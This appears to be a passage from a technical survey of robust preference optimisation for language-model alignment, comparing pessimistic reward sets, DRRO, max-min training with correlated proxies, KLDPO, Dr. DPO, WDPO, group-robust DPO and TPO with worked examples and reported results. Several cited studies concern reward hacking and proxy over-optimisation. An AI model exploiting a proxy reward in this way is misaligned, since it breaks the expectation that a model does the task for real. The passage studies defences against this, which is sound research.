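Only differences between margins affect the policy. If the average reward is set to zero, as is conventional in Robust DPO, C loses 0.16ρ relative to A, although given the data, the estimated gap between their rewards could be wrong by up to 0.51ρ. If C's reward is set to zero instead, pessimism favours C, the response with the least evidence. It is therefore safest to set the reward of a well-documented response to zero.

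The theoretical radius is also too large to use directly. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, p is 5%, and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, then ρ is about 23. C's margin in the first column is then 7.8, although no two rewards can differ by more than 2. Reducing the margin to 0.5 would take about 240 times as many comparisons. The theorem also applies only if a chain of comparisons links all the responses to a prompt. A typical preference dataset has one pair per prompt, so it gives no information about any third response. In practice, the developer has to tune the radius.

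No retraining is necessary, because the worst reward in the set is the estimate minus the margin κ(y). The optimal policy is therefore the ordinary DPO policy with each probability multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β) and the results rescaled. At β = 0.1, an extra margin of 0.3 cuts a response's relative probability to 5% of what it was.

The evidence for language models is thin. In a small grid world with unevenly spread comparisons, Ahmed and colleagues found that Robust DPO earned 0.609 against DPO's 0.570 and broke constraints 73% less often. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, they reweighted responses by an ambiguity score instead of the graph margins. Accuracy at picking the preferred response stayed at 58% (confidence interval 48% to 67%), while the average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses rose from 22.0 to 23.1. If the score is the same for every response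 to a prompt, as their description suggests, rescaling cancels it and the policy does not change.

### Preferences without a reward

All these sets assume that a reward explains people's choices, which rules out circular preferences. Without that assumption, a developer can learn a preference function P(y beats y′ | x) and score a policy by its win rate against an opponent. A pessimistic version takes the lowest win rate over all opponents and over all preference functions that fit the data.

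The responses available to the opponent need to be limited. Otherwise it can choose responses absent from the comparison data, and under some preference function in the set, those responses will win almost every time. Every policy then has a worst-case win rate near zero, so the objective doesn't distinguish between policies.

In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) derive pessimistic objectives for general preferences and two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO. They report that both resisted over-optimisation when used to train models to summarise documents and act as helpful assistants. The algorithms also work with ordinary reward models.

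### From a Wasserstein set to a bound on the rewards

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that worst value is often the wrong target. Because users differ, the paper treats the true reward as a distribution over reward vectors, each listing one user's rewards for all n possible responses to a prompt.

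The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within δ of the learned reward vector r̂. The training method uses the version in which the distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

This set is simpler than it looks. A policy's average reward depends only on the mean vector s of the distribution. If the vectors are on average within δ of r̂, their mean is too, because averaging can only cancel deviations. Conversely, a distribution that puts all its probability on s reaches any such mean. The set therefore reduces to

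Σ |sᵢ − r̂ᵢ| ≤ δ.

For each prompt, the adversary can change the rewards by a total of at most δ. Disagreement between users has no effect, so a response that half of them rate 10 and half rate −10 counts the same as one that everybody rates 0.

### Worst value against worst regret

Write πᵢ for the probability of response i. To minimise the policy's average reward, the adversary spends the whole budget on lowering the most probable response:

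worst value = Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ − δ max πᵢ.

To maximise regret, the adversary can spend the whole budget on raising one response. The best policy would switch to that response and gain δ, while the trained policy gains only δπᵢ:

worst regret = δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ.

Take three responses with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and let δ = 2:

| Probabilities | Average proxy reward | Worst value | Worst regret |
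|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The second policy has the lowest worst regret of any policy, and the third has the highest worst value.

The worst-value penalty, δ max πᵢ, depends on how concentrated the policy is but not on which response is most likely. Moving 1% of probability from the first response to the second lowers the proxy reward by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.02, so the objective improves until the two probabilities are equal. The proxy rewards determine which responses the policy uses, but the first response's higher proxy reward does not give it a larger share than the second.

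Minimising worst regret keeps that preference. If the policy always gives the first response, its regret is largest when the second is really worth 4. Giving the second response some probability reduces that regret but increases the regret if the first is worth 5, and the two become equal when the second response's probability reaches 25%.

Wang and colleagues call the general solution water-filling. Order the responses from best to worst. For some threshold t, each response except the best gets probability

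πᵢ = max(r̂ᵢ − t, 0) / δ,

and the best one gets the rest. To find t, start at the level where Σ max(r̂ᵢ − t, 0) = δ, and raise it if necessary until the gaps r̂₁ − r̂ᵢ of the responses above it add up to at most δ. In the example, (3 − t) + (2 − t) = 2 gives t = 1.5. The only gap above that level is 1, so t stays there. The second response gets 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the third, at 0, is below the threshold. A larger δ lowers the threshold and brings in more responses.

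They also prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the worst-regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-value policy. But then always giving the response the proxy ranks highest does at least as well as either. The methods are useful when the ranking may be wrong, and in that case the worst-value policy can earn more. For example, if the true rewards are 2, 3 and 0, which the set allows, the worst-value policy earns 2.5 and the worst-regret policy earns 2.25.

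### When regret is the less cautious choice

The comparison depends on the shape of the set. Suppose the adversary can instead change each reward by up to 1. For worst regret, Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a total budget of 2, so the best policy still hedges, with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For worst value, the adversary lowers all three rewards by 1. This leaves their order unchanged, so the best policy always gives the first response, without hedging.

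When the margins of uncertainty reflect the evidence, minimising the worst regret can be dangerous. Suppose response A is certainly worth 3, while response C has an estimated reward of 0 but could be worth anything from −10 to 10. Maximising the worst value means always choosing A, which carries a regret of 7 if C turns out to be worth 10. Minimising the worst regret means choosing C 35% of the time, which makes the regret equal whether C is worth 10 or −10. If C is worth −10, that policy averages −1.55, while always choosing A gives 3.

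Minimising regret gives a missed opportunity the same weight as a harm of the same size. That may be reasonable for the style of a summary, where a developer wants most of the available improvement. It is a poor fit for medical or security advice if the developer mainly wants to avoid very bad answers.

As the budget δ grows, both solutions approach the uniform distribution, and sampling uniformly from all possible texts produces gibberish. The budget covers every possible text, so even a tiny error per text adds up to an enormous δ. The exact solution therefore shows how hedging works among a few good candidates, and a training method has to restrict it to those.

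### A bonus for neglected responses

The training method, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), works within the groups of responses that GRPO samples. Differentiating the worst-regret objective gives each response its proxy reward plus a bonus. In the exact version, the entire bonus δ goes to the response with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, which favours a high proxy reward and a low probability under the policy. Subtracting a margin from poorly documented responses does the opposite.

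A sampled group will usually miss that response, so a softer version spreads the bonus. Let G be the group size, πₖ response k's share of the group's total probability, b the rescaled budget and τ a temperature. With eₖ = exp((r̂ₖ − bπₖ)/τ),

bonus for k = b G eₖ / Σⱼ (eⱼ/πⱼ).

GRPO then standardises the rewards, including the bonuses, as usual. At b = 40 and τ = 2, if two responses are equally good but one has a share ten percentage points lower, its bonus is 7.4 times as large.

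Taken literally, this formula makes the bonus nearly vanish when one response has a very small share. If 16 responses have equal shares and equal rewards, the bonuses add up to 40. If one of them has a share of one in a million, the total falls to about 0.01 at most, because the term eⱼ/πⱼ for that response dominates the sum. The probabilities of whole texts can easily differ by such factors, so this may happen in many groups unless the code handles them differently.

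The budget can also grow during training:

b = b₀ + α KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The adversarial form of the KL penalty justifies this. It implies that the average error under π is at most a multiple of KL(π ‖ π_ref) plus a term that stays constant during training. As before, heavy-tailed errors make that term infinite. Here the KL divergence only sets the size of the bonus, and nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference.

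### How DRRO performed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, on prompts from a public dialogue dataset. The proxy was a reward model of 184 million parameters, and a separate, larger reward model supplied the gold reward. Each run made 300 updates with 16 responses per prompt. The scores are gains over the starting policy, averaged over five random seeds, at the point where each method's gold reward peaked:

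| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-value DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Worst-value DRO did worse than using no robustness, which fits the argument that it discards useful information in this kind of set. The regret objective was not enough by itself, since DRRO scored below GRPO when one response got the whole bonus. DRRO's lead therefore depends on the soft bonus and the growing budget. The ensembles were at a disadvantage because they combined five reward models built on small, older language models, while most of the other methods used the stronger proxy.

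The size of the lead also depended on the proxy. In the main experiment, the proxy and gold models agreed on 85.7% of test pairs. The methods finished close together when the proxy agreed on 95.2%. When it agreed on only 73.6%, over-optimisation was stronger and the methods differed more.

Several experimental choices favour DRRO or limit what the result can show. The researchers tried at least 25 combinations of DRRO's settings and tuned them with the stronger reward model, which stands in for real human judgements and which a developer would not have. They report no similar search for GRPO or PPO. The gold reward was also a learned model, and it labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the main proxy, so the experiment cannot detect a flaw that both models reward. The policy was very small, and its responses had at most 128 tokens.

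None of the methods had a KL penalty in its loss. In the summarisation experiment by Xu and colleagues, adding one to ordinary PPO removed almost all the advantage of a pessimistic reward. DRRO's lead of 0.16 over GRPO could shrink in the same way.

### Proxies known only to correlate with the true reward

Sometimes a developer has no confidence set but has reason to think the proxy tracks true quality on ordinary responses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) turns this belief into an ambiguity set containing every reward whose correlation with the proxy under the reference policy is a given value c.

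Rescale the proxy P and the true reward R so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set then has the form

R = cP + √(1 − c²) W,

where W also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. Let m be the trained policy's average proxy reward. The first part contributes cm. The adversary chooses W to be low wherever the policy has raised a response's probability by more than a straight-line function of the proxy would predict. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the worst true reward is

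c m − √(1 − c²) √(χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − m²).

The reference policy scores 0 on this scale, so a positive value guarantees an improvement. This happens when m² > (1 − c²) χ². If the proxy is normally distributed under the reference policy, the standard KL-penalised policy with average proxy reward m is m²/2 nats from the reference and has χ² = e^(m²) − 1. The guarantee then runs out quickly:

| Correlation c | Largest proxy gain with a guarantee | KL in nats |
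|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.58 standard deviations | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 2.38 | 2.8 |

Even a correlation of 0.99 gives no guarantee at the 30 or so nats that the policies in the DRRO benchmark reached.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded speed while the true reward measured commuting time. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out political costs. The others were insulin control, a grid world about watering tomatoes, and a language model trained on a reward model of 70 million parameters and judged by one of 8 billion. The main baseline was ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan that penalises √χ² without the correction for m². The true rewards were:

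| Setting | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin, in thousands | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

For the language model, a reward ensemble reached 16.12. Max-min beat the reference policy in all five settings, while ORPO fell below it in the pandemic simulation. ORPO did better than max-min in three of the settings, but its tuning used the true reward.

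Max-min did clearly better on the worst-case measure that it optimises, scoring −268 against −19,600 in traffic and −0.10 against −1.84 for the language model. But its worst-case scores were negative in all five settings, while the reference policy scores exactly 0 on the same measure. Training therefore did not reach the optimum of the max-min objective, and the improvements in true reward came without a guarantee.

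A variant restricts the adversary to non-negative weights on known features. In the pandemic simulation, it raised the true reward to −9.9, the best result. The adversary's weights also show which features make a policy vulnerable. For the max-min traffic policy, the adversary put almost all the weight on the distance between cars. The variant's advantage shrank when the evaluation included features missing from the proxy, for the same reason that a linear confidence set fails when the true reward is not linear.

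The results depend heavily on c. In the tomato setting, training with c = 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, but c = 0.1 gave 0.13 and c = 0.7 gave 0.16, both far below the reference policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value. A developer could instead estimate the correlation from human ratings of a few hundred of the reference policy's responses. With 200 ratings and a true correlation of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.06.

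For a language model, this correlation should be computed across responses to the same prompt. If the proxy and the raters both give high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones, the overall correlation may be 0.9 even though the proxy does not separate good answers from bad ones to the same question. Training changes the policy's responses but not the prompts it receives, so only the correlation within prompts can help improve the policy.

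## Training on preference data that may differ from deployment

The methods above take the recorded comparisons as given and consider different rewards that could explain them. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three reasons why users' preferences may differ from the recorded ones: annotators vary, the data may come from a selective sample, and preferences drift over time. Distributionally robust training guards against these differences by optimizing performance on the worst-case dataset near the recorded one.

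### Prompts, preferences, labels and groups

Each record comes from a group of annotators g, and contains a prompt x, a pair of responses and a choice between them. Its probability is the product

P(g) × P(x | g) × P(pair | g, x) × P(choice | g, x, pair).

A group g is under-represented if its share P(g) is smaller in the data than at deployment, for example if Japanese users supply 2% of the comparisons but 20% of the traffic. Prompts change when the same users start asking about tax instead of travel. Preferences change when the same users, shown the same two answers, start to prefer the shorter one.

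Wrong labels also affect the last factor, but they are recording errors rather than changes in what people want. If an annotator clicked the wrong button, the developer wants training to ignore that record. With the other three problems, an unusual record may resemble the data seen in deployment, so the developer wants training to learn more from it.

The robust version of DPO has the same form for every kind of shift:

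minimise over π the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ],

where ℓ is the DPO loss on one comparison and U contains the distributions within δ of the recorded data. The measure of distance determines which changes count as small. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about robust DPO: the shift that training protects against depends on the kind of set as well as its radius.

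### Total variation

Mandal and colleagues use the total variation distance, which lets the adversary move a total weight of δ between the comparisons in a training batch. The adversary raises the weighted loss most by moving all of this weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest.

A batch of four comparisons with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.4 has an average loss of 1.0. Setting δ = 0.2 changes the weights from 25% each to 5%, 25%, 25% and 45%, which raises the weighted loss to 1.44. In a batch of 64, the same δ would give the comparison with the highest loss about 22% of the weight, 14 times its usual share, and δ = 1 would give it all the weight.

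Mandal and colleagues used this method to train reward models on 400,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. They tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over five runs:

| δ | Average | Reasoning | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 44.3 ± 0.4 |
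| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 42.5 ± 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 33.5 ± 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.3 ± 7.5 |

The best average score is within the noise of ordinary training. Reasoning probably improved, but in the one run with detailed results, nearly all of the gain came from a single subset of questions. Accuracy clearly fell on hard chat prompts, which were already the weakest category. Training for robustness to the hardest preference pairs evidently does not always improve accuracy on the hardest test category.

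The DPO version worked with much larger radii. Its scores rose on two unfamiliar test sets, from 61.1 to 64.4 on MT-Bench at δ = 0.4 and from 69.2 to 70.6 on HHH Alignment at δ = 0.8. Its score also rose on held-out data from the training source, from 60.9 to 64.5 at δ = 1. A method that gives up average performance for protection shouldn't improve on data from the training source, so part of the gain may have a different cause, such as faster learning from hard pairs.

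Robust PPO gained less. At δ = 0.1 it scored one or two points above ordinary PPO on the two unfamiliar test sets, and larger values of δ brought no consistent gain. One problem is that robust PPO gives more weight to prompts with low rewards, even though comparisons leave the reward's zero point for each prompt arbitrary. The DPO loss avoids this problem because it uses only reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

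### KL divergence and exponential reweighting

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use KL divergence in a method called KLDPO. In its penalised form, the adversary chooses weights qᵢ for the n comparisons in a batch and pays τ for every nat of divergence from equal weights. It maximises

Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ), with Σ qᵢ = 1.

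This is the problem of the adversary who pays to shift the reward, with losses in place of rewards and the sign reversed. The same tilting argument therefore moves weight towards high losses:

qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ).

The robust loss is τ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)], which moves from the average loss towards the highest as τ falls. A hard limit on the divergence gives weights of the same exponential form, with τ set by the limit. KLDPO fixes τ instead, so the effective radius shrinks as the losses become more alike.

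Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons and compute the DPO loss of each under the current policy.
2. Divide each loss by τ, exponentiate the results and rescale them to sum to one.
3. Hold these weights fixed and add up the weighted losses.
4. Update the policy to reduce the sum.

For the four losses above at τ = 1, the exponentials are 1.22, 1.65, 2.46 and 11.02, which add up to 16.35. The weights are 7%, 10%, 15% and 67%, and the weighted loss is 1.82.

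The adversary can only reweight examples in the current batch. A kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the data is missing from about half of all batches of 64, and in those batches the extra weight goes to other examples.

In a small test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 policies on preferences that mostly favored fearful text, then evaluated them on preferences that increasingly favored angry text. DPO did best close to the training mix and got much worse as the preferences shifted, while KLDPO stayed roughly level.

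They also trained Llama models on preferences from ArmoRM, a public reward model, and gave them general ability tests. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, later trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on preferences from the same reward model, and their results change the picture. Scores are in per cent:

| Test | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | DPO, later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
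| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62 | 72 | 75 | 75.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 3 | 24 | 22 | 19.5 |
| Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | 44 | 34 | 36 | 38.0 |

KLDPO appears to improve greatly on the first DPO run in mathematics and instruction following, but only slightly on the later run. The training procedures differed in some details, but it seems likely that the first DPO run damaged the model's mathematical ability and that KLDPO mostly avoided this damage.

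These values of τ are very small. At τ = 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 22,000 times as much weight, so an update may depend almost entirely on one pair. Such small values may have been safe because Xu and colleagues labelled the highest-scoring of ten responses as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. Labels chosen this way contain few errors by the reward model's own standard, whereas human labels are noisier.

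### When a high loss means a wrong label

The fourth comparison in the batch has a loss of 2.4. It may be a legal question, a type underrepresented in the data, on which the policy still favours the worse answer. In that case, the extra weight is useful. But it may also be an ordinary question on which the annotator clicked the wrong button, so that the extra weight goes to a labelling error.

The DPO margin M is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, and the loss is ℓ(M) = log(1 + e^(−M)). A loss of 2.4 means a margin of −2.3. With the labels swapped, the margin would be 2.3 and the loss 0.1, the lowest in the batch. If the annotator mislabeled the pair, the policy had ranked the responses correctly, and KLDPO is putting two thirds of the weight on training it to reproduce the mistake. The loss is 2.4 whether or not the label is correct, so no rule based on the loss alone can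 distinguish the two cases.

Changed preferences raise the same question. Suppose many people judge one pair and 90% choose response A. If the policy is flexible enough, ordinary DPO learns to predict A with a probability of 90%. KLDPO at τ = 1 minimises

0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 75%. As τ approaches zero, p approaches 50%. That is a sensible hedge if the 10% are a minority that may grow by deployment. If they are slips, it only makes the policy less sure of a correct answer.

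Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, measured the damage. They trained Mistral-7B on dialogue and summarisation data to which they had added two machine-written responses per prompt. They tried three training losses: a version of DPO for ranked lists, and two other ranking losses called RRHF and LIRE. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's response to the dataset's preferred one, in per cent. The last column is for their own method, DoRA:

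| Loss and task | Ordinary training | KL worst case | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue | 75.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| DPO, summaries | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0 | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8 | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5 | 70.0 | 81.0 |

Plain KL reweighting barely changed DPO's performance and seriously hurt performance in three of the other four cases. Zhu and colleagues warn that a few noisy examples with very large losses can dominate the objective.

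DoRA multiplies each loss by a calibration factor before exponentiating it. The factor is set by small classifiers that estimate how likely each response is to come from the human-preferred distribution. A comparison with a high loss and atypical responses gets little weight. The same rule would reduce the weight of a neglected group if its preferred answers look unusual. DoRA also needs preferred responses from a single source. On UltraFeedback, where preferred responses come from many models, DoRA lowered DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.8% to 18.3%.

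### Dr. DPO gives hard pairs less weight

A developer who mainly fears wrong labels can reverse the weighting. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, with the loss

−β′ log[(1/n) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/β′)].

Its weights are proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/β′), so pairs with a high loss count for less. The objective is the minimum over Q of E_Q[ℓ] + β′ KL(Q ‖ P), where P is the recorded data, so it uses the most favourable reweighting, the opposite of KLDPO's. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as optimising against the worst case. In their two-pair example, a correct pair gets twice its normal weight and a mislabelled pair gets almost none.

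For the four comparisons above, the methods assign these weights. The last column is the fourth comparison's share of the total push on the margins, which for each pair is its weight times 1 − e^(−ℓ):

| Method | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 0.9 | Loss 2.4 | Share of push from the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| Total variation, δ = 0.2 | 5% | 25% | 25% | 45% | 62% |
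| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 7% | 10% | 15% | 67% | 81% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 43% | 32% | 21% | 5% | 12% |

Ordinary DPO already learns most from the pair it gets most wrong. KLDPO strengthens this tendency and Dr. DPO removes it.

At the default β′ = 1, exp(−ℓ) is the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the recorded choice. Dr. DPO therefore maximises the average probability of the recorded choices, whereas DPO maximises their average log probability. In the 90% example, the average probability is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is largest at p = 100%, so the optimum reflects only the majority's preference. This is appropriate if the other 10% of choices are mistakes, but not if they reflect the preferences of a real minority.

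Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on about 170,000 dialogues and flipped a share of the labels at random. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, in per cent, was:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 64.2 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 58.8 |

The best β′ fell as the noise increased. When GPT-4 compared Dr. DPO's answers with the dataset's preferred answers, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no labels flipped to 61.7% with 40% flipped. More label errors should not produce better answers, so the accuracy figures are more reliable evidence. Wu and colleagues suggest that Dr. DPO's lead over DPO with no flips may come from errors already in the dataset. But when Zhu and colleagues tested two larger models on the same dialogue data without added flips, Dr. DPO beat DPO by only 0.4 and 0.1 points, well within the error.

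As with reward ensembles, randomly flipped labels are an easier test than a bias that most annotators share. If the policy has learned such a bias, the comparisons in which a careful annotator resisted it have the highest losses, so Dr. DPO gives less weight to the correct labels.

### Wasserstein distance and nearby prompts

Reweighting the data cannot add prompts that are missing from it. Wasserstein distance, used above for sets of rewards, lets the adversary replace each recorded comparison with a similar one that is missing from the data, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the two.

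Suppose the adversary moves example zᵢ by a small amount vᵢ, and the root-mean-square size of these moves may not exceed δ. Each loss rises by about ∇ℓᵢ · vᵢ, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the example. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the adversary does best by moving each example along its own gradient, and the worst-case loss is roughly

average of ℓᵢ + δ √(average of ‖∇ℓᵢ‖²).

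Xu and colleagues train on this sum and call the method WDPO. The second term penalises a policy whose loss would change a lot if the wording changed a little. Training with it requires gradients of gradients, which take so much computing power that they could train only KLDPO at 8 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, WDPO scored 62% on instruction following, compared with 55% for DPO and 74% for KLDPO.

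Text has no natural measure of a small change, so in practice the adversary shifts the numerical vectors that represent it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* cautions that distances between these vectors may not match what people find similar. The vectors for "Is it safe to take these pills together?" and "Is it unsafe to take these pills together?" may be close together, although the questions have opposite answers.

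Robust training does not seem to inherently need far more data than ordinary DPO, although early theory suggested that it did. Xu and colleagues proved that, with n comparisons, the error in the policy's parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4) for both of their methods, against n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At that rate, halving the error would take 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) replaces the logistic loss with a regression on reward differences and proves that robust training can reach the ordinary rate. The slower rate therefore seems to come from the earlier proof technique or the choice of loss.

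### Reweighting whole groups

If the developer knows which groups are at risk, the adversary can reweight groups instead of single comparisons. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) minimise the loss of the group whose average DPO loss is currently highest. They call the method GRPO, an abbreviation also used for group relative policy optimisation, for example in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the group-robust method, a group is a set of people or topics, while in group relative policy optimisation it is a set of responses sampled for one prompt.

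Training keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by exp(η × the group's loss) and rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose two groups start at 50% each, with losses of 0.4 and 0.8, and η = 0.5. After one update, the weights are 45% and 55%. If the losses stay the same for ten updates, the weights reach 12% and 88%. The policy then learns mostly from the second group until that group's loss falls below the first group's.

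Averaging over a group makes a single wrong label almost harmless, but many wrong labels in a group are still a problem. If 30% of a group's labels are random flips, its average loss cannot fall below 0.61 even for a perfect policy, compared with 0.33 for a group with 10%. The weight would keep moving to the noisier group even after there is nothing more to learn from it. A developer could correct for this by training a separate model on each group alone and subtracting that model's loss from the group's loss.

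Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B to prefer each country's most common answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Group-robust training improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. Most of the weight went to two countries, apparently Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China, so weighting by group size alone would have missed them. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar sizes and difficulty.

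The prompts in this experiment contained the country, so the policy could give each country a different answer. Without such information, it has to give every group the same answer. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case in which the annotators' groups are unknown. The method learns several reward models and estimates which annotators each one fits, then trains the policy to maximise its average reward under whichever model gives the lowest average. Suppose response A is worth 8 to 80% of people and 1 to the rest, while response C is worth 6 and 5 respectively. The average favours A, by 6.6 to 5.8, but the max-min rule favours C because its lowest reward is 5, compared with 1 for A.

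The max-min rule requires the groups' rewards to share a zero point, which comparisons do not determine. If the minority's rewards were all 10 higher, the rule would choose A. *MPO* (2025) also notes that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

### TPO: a separate radius for each kind of shift

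Jian and Yang combine three adversaries in their method, TPO. The first reweights groups within a total variation limit. The second shifts the vector that represents each prompt while the two responses and the label stay fixed, and the third flips labels.

The label adversary has a simple solution. If it flips a label with probability ρ, the expected loss is

(1 − ρ) ℓ(M) + ρ ℓ(−M) = ℓ(M) + ρM,

because ℓ(−M) − ℓ(M) = M. Flipping raises the loss only when M is positive, so the robust loss is ℓ(M) + ρ max(M, 0). Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the margin up without limit. With the penalty, the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for ρ below one half. At ρ = 5% it is 2.9, at which point the policy predicts the recorded choice with a probability of 95%.

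For positive margins, this is the same as label smoothing, an older technique that Wu and colleagues had tested under the name conservative DPO. In their tests it made almost no difference, with an accuracy of 63.5% with no preferences flipped and 55.3% with 40% flipped, compared with 63.6% and 55.2% for DPO.

Jian and Yang created shifts of each kind in a dataset of emotional text. They changed the proportions of six clusters, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the mix of two rewards behind the preferences. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy on the worst-off group, in per cent, was:

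| Method | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 77.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| WDPO | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| TPO, labels only | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| TPO | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

The full method did best in three of the four columns. But the prompt component beat the group component under group shift and the label component under preference shift, so neither was the best component for the shift it was designed for. Moving the prompt vectors seems to help generally, perhaps by discouraging the policy from memorising exact wording. With Llama-3.2-1B and all three shifts, WDPO and Dr. DPO averaged 86.7% and 85.5%, below plain DPO's 87.4%, so the ranking of these methods also depends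 on the model.

In a separate test, Jian and Yang flipped training labels. When they flipped labels at random, rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate, did best. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones.

### Choosing the radius

The expected shift gives a first estimate of the radius to use. If legal questions rise from 5% to 15% of prompts and all others shrink in proportion, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.07 nats. But if 5% of the labels are wrong, an adversary that can reweight single comparisons within this radius can triple the weight of those labels instead. When the expected shift concerns topics or user groups, it is safer to let the adversary reweight only whole topics or groups.

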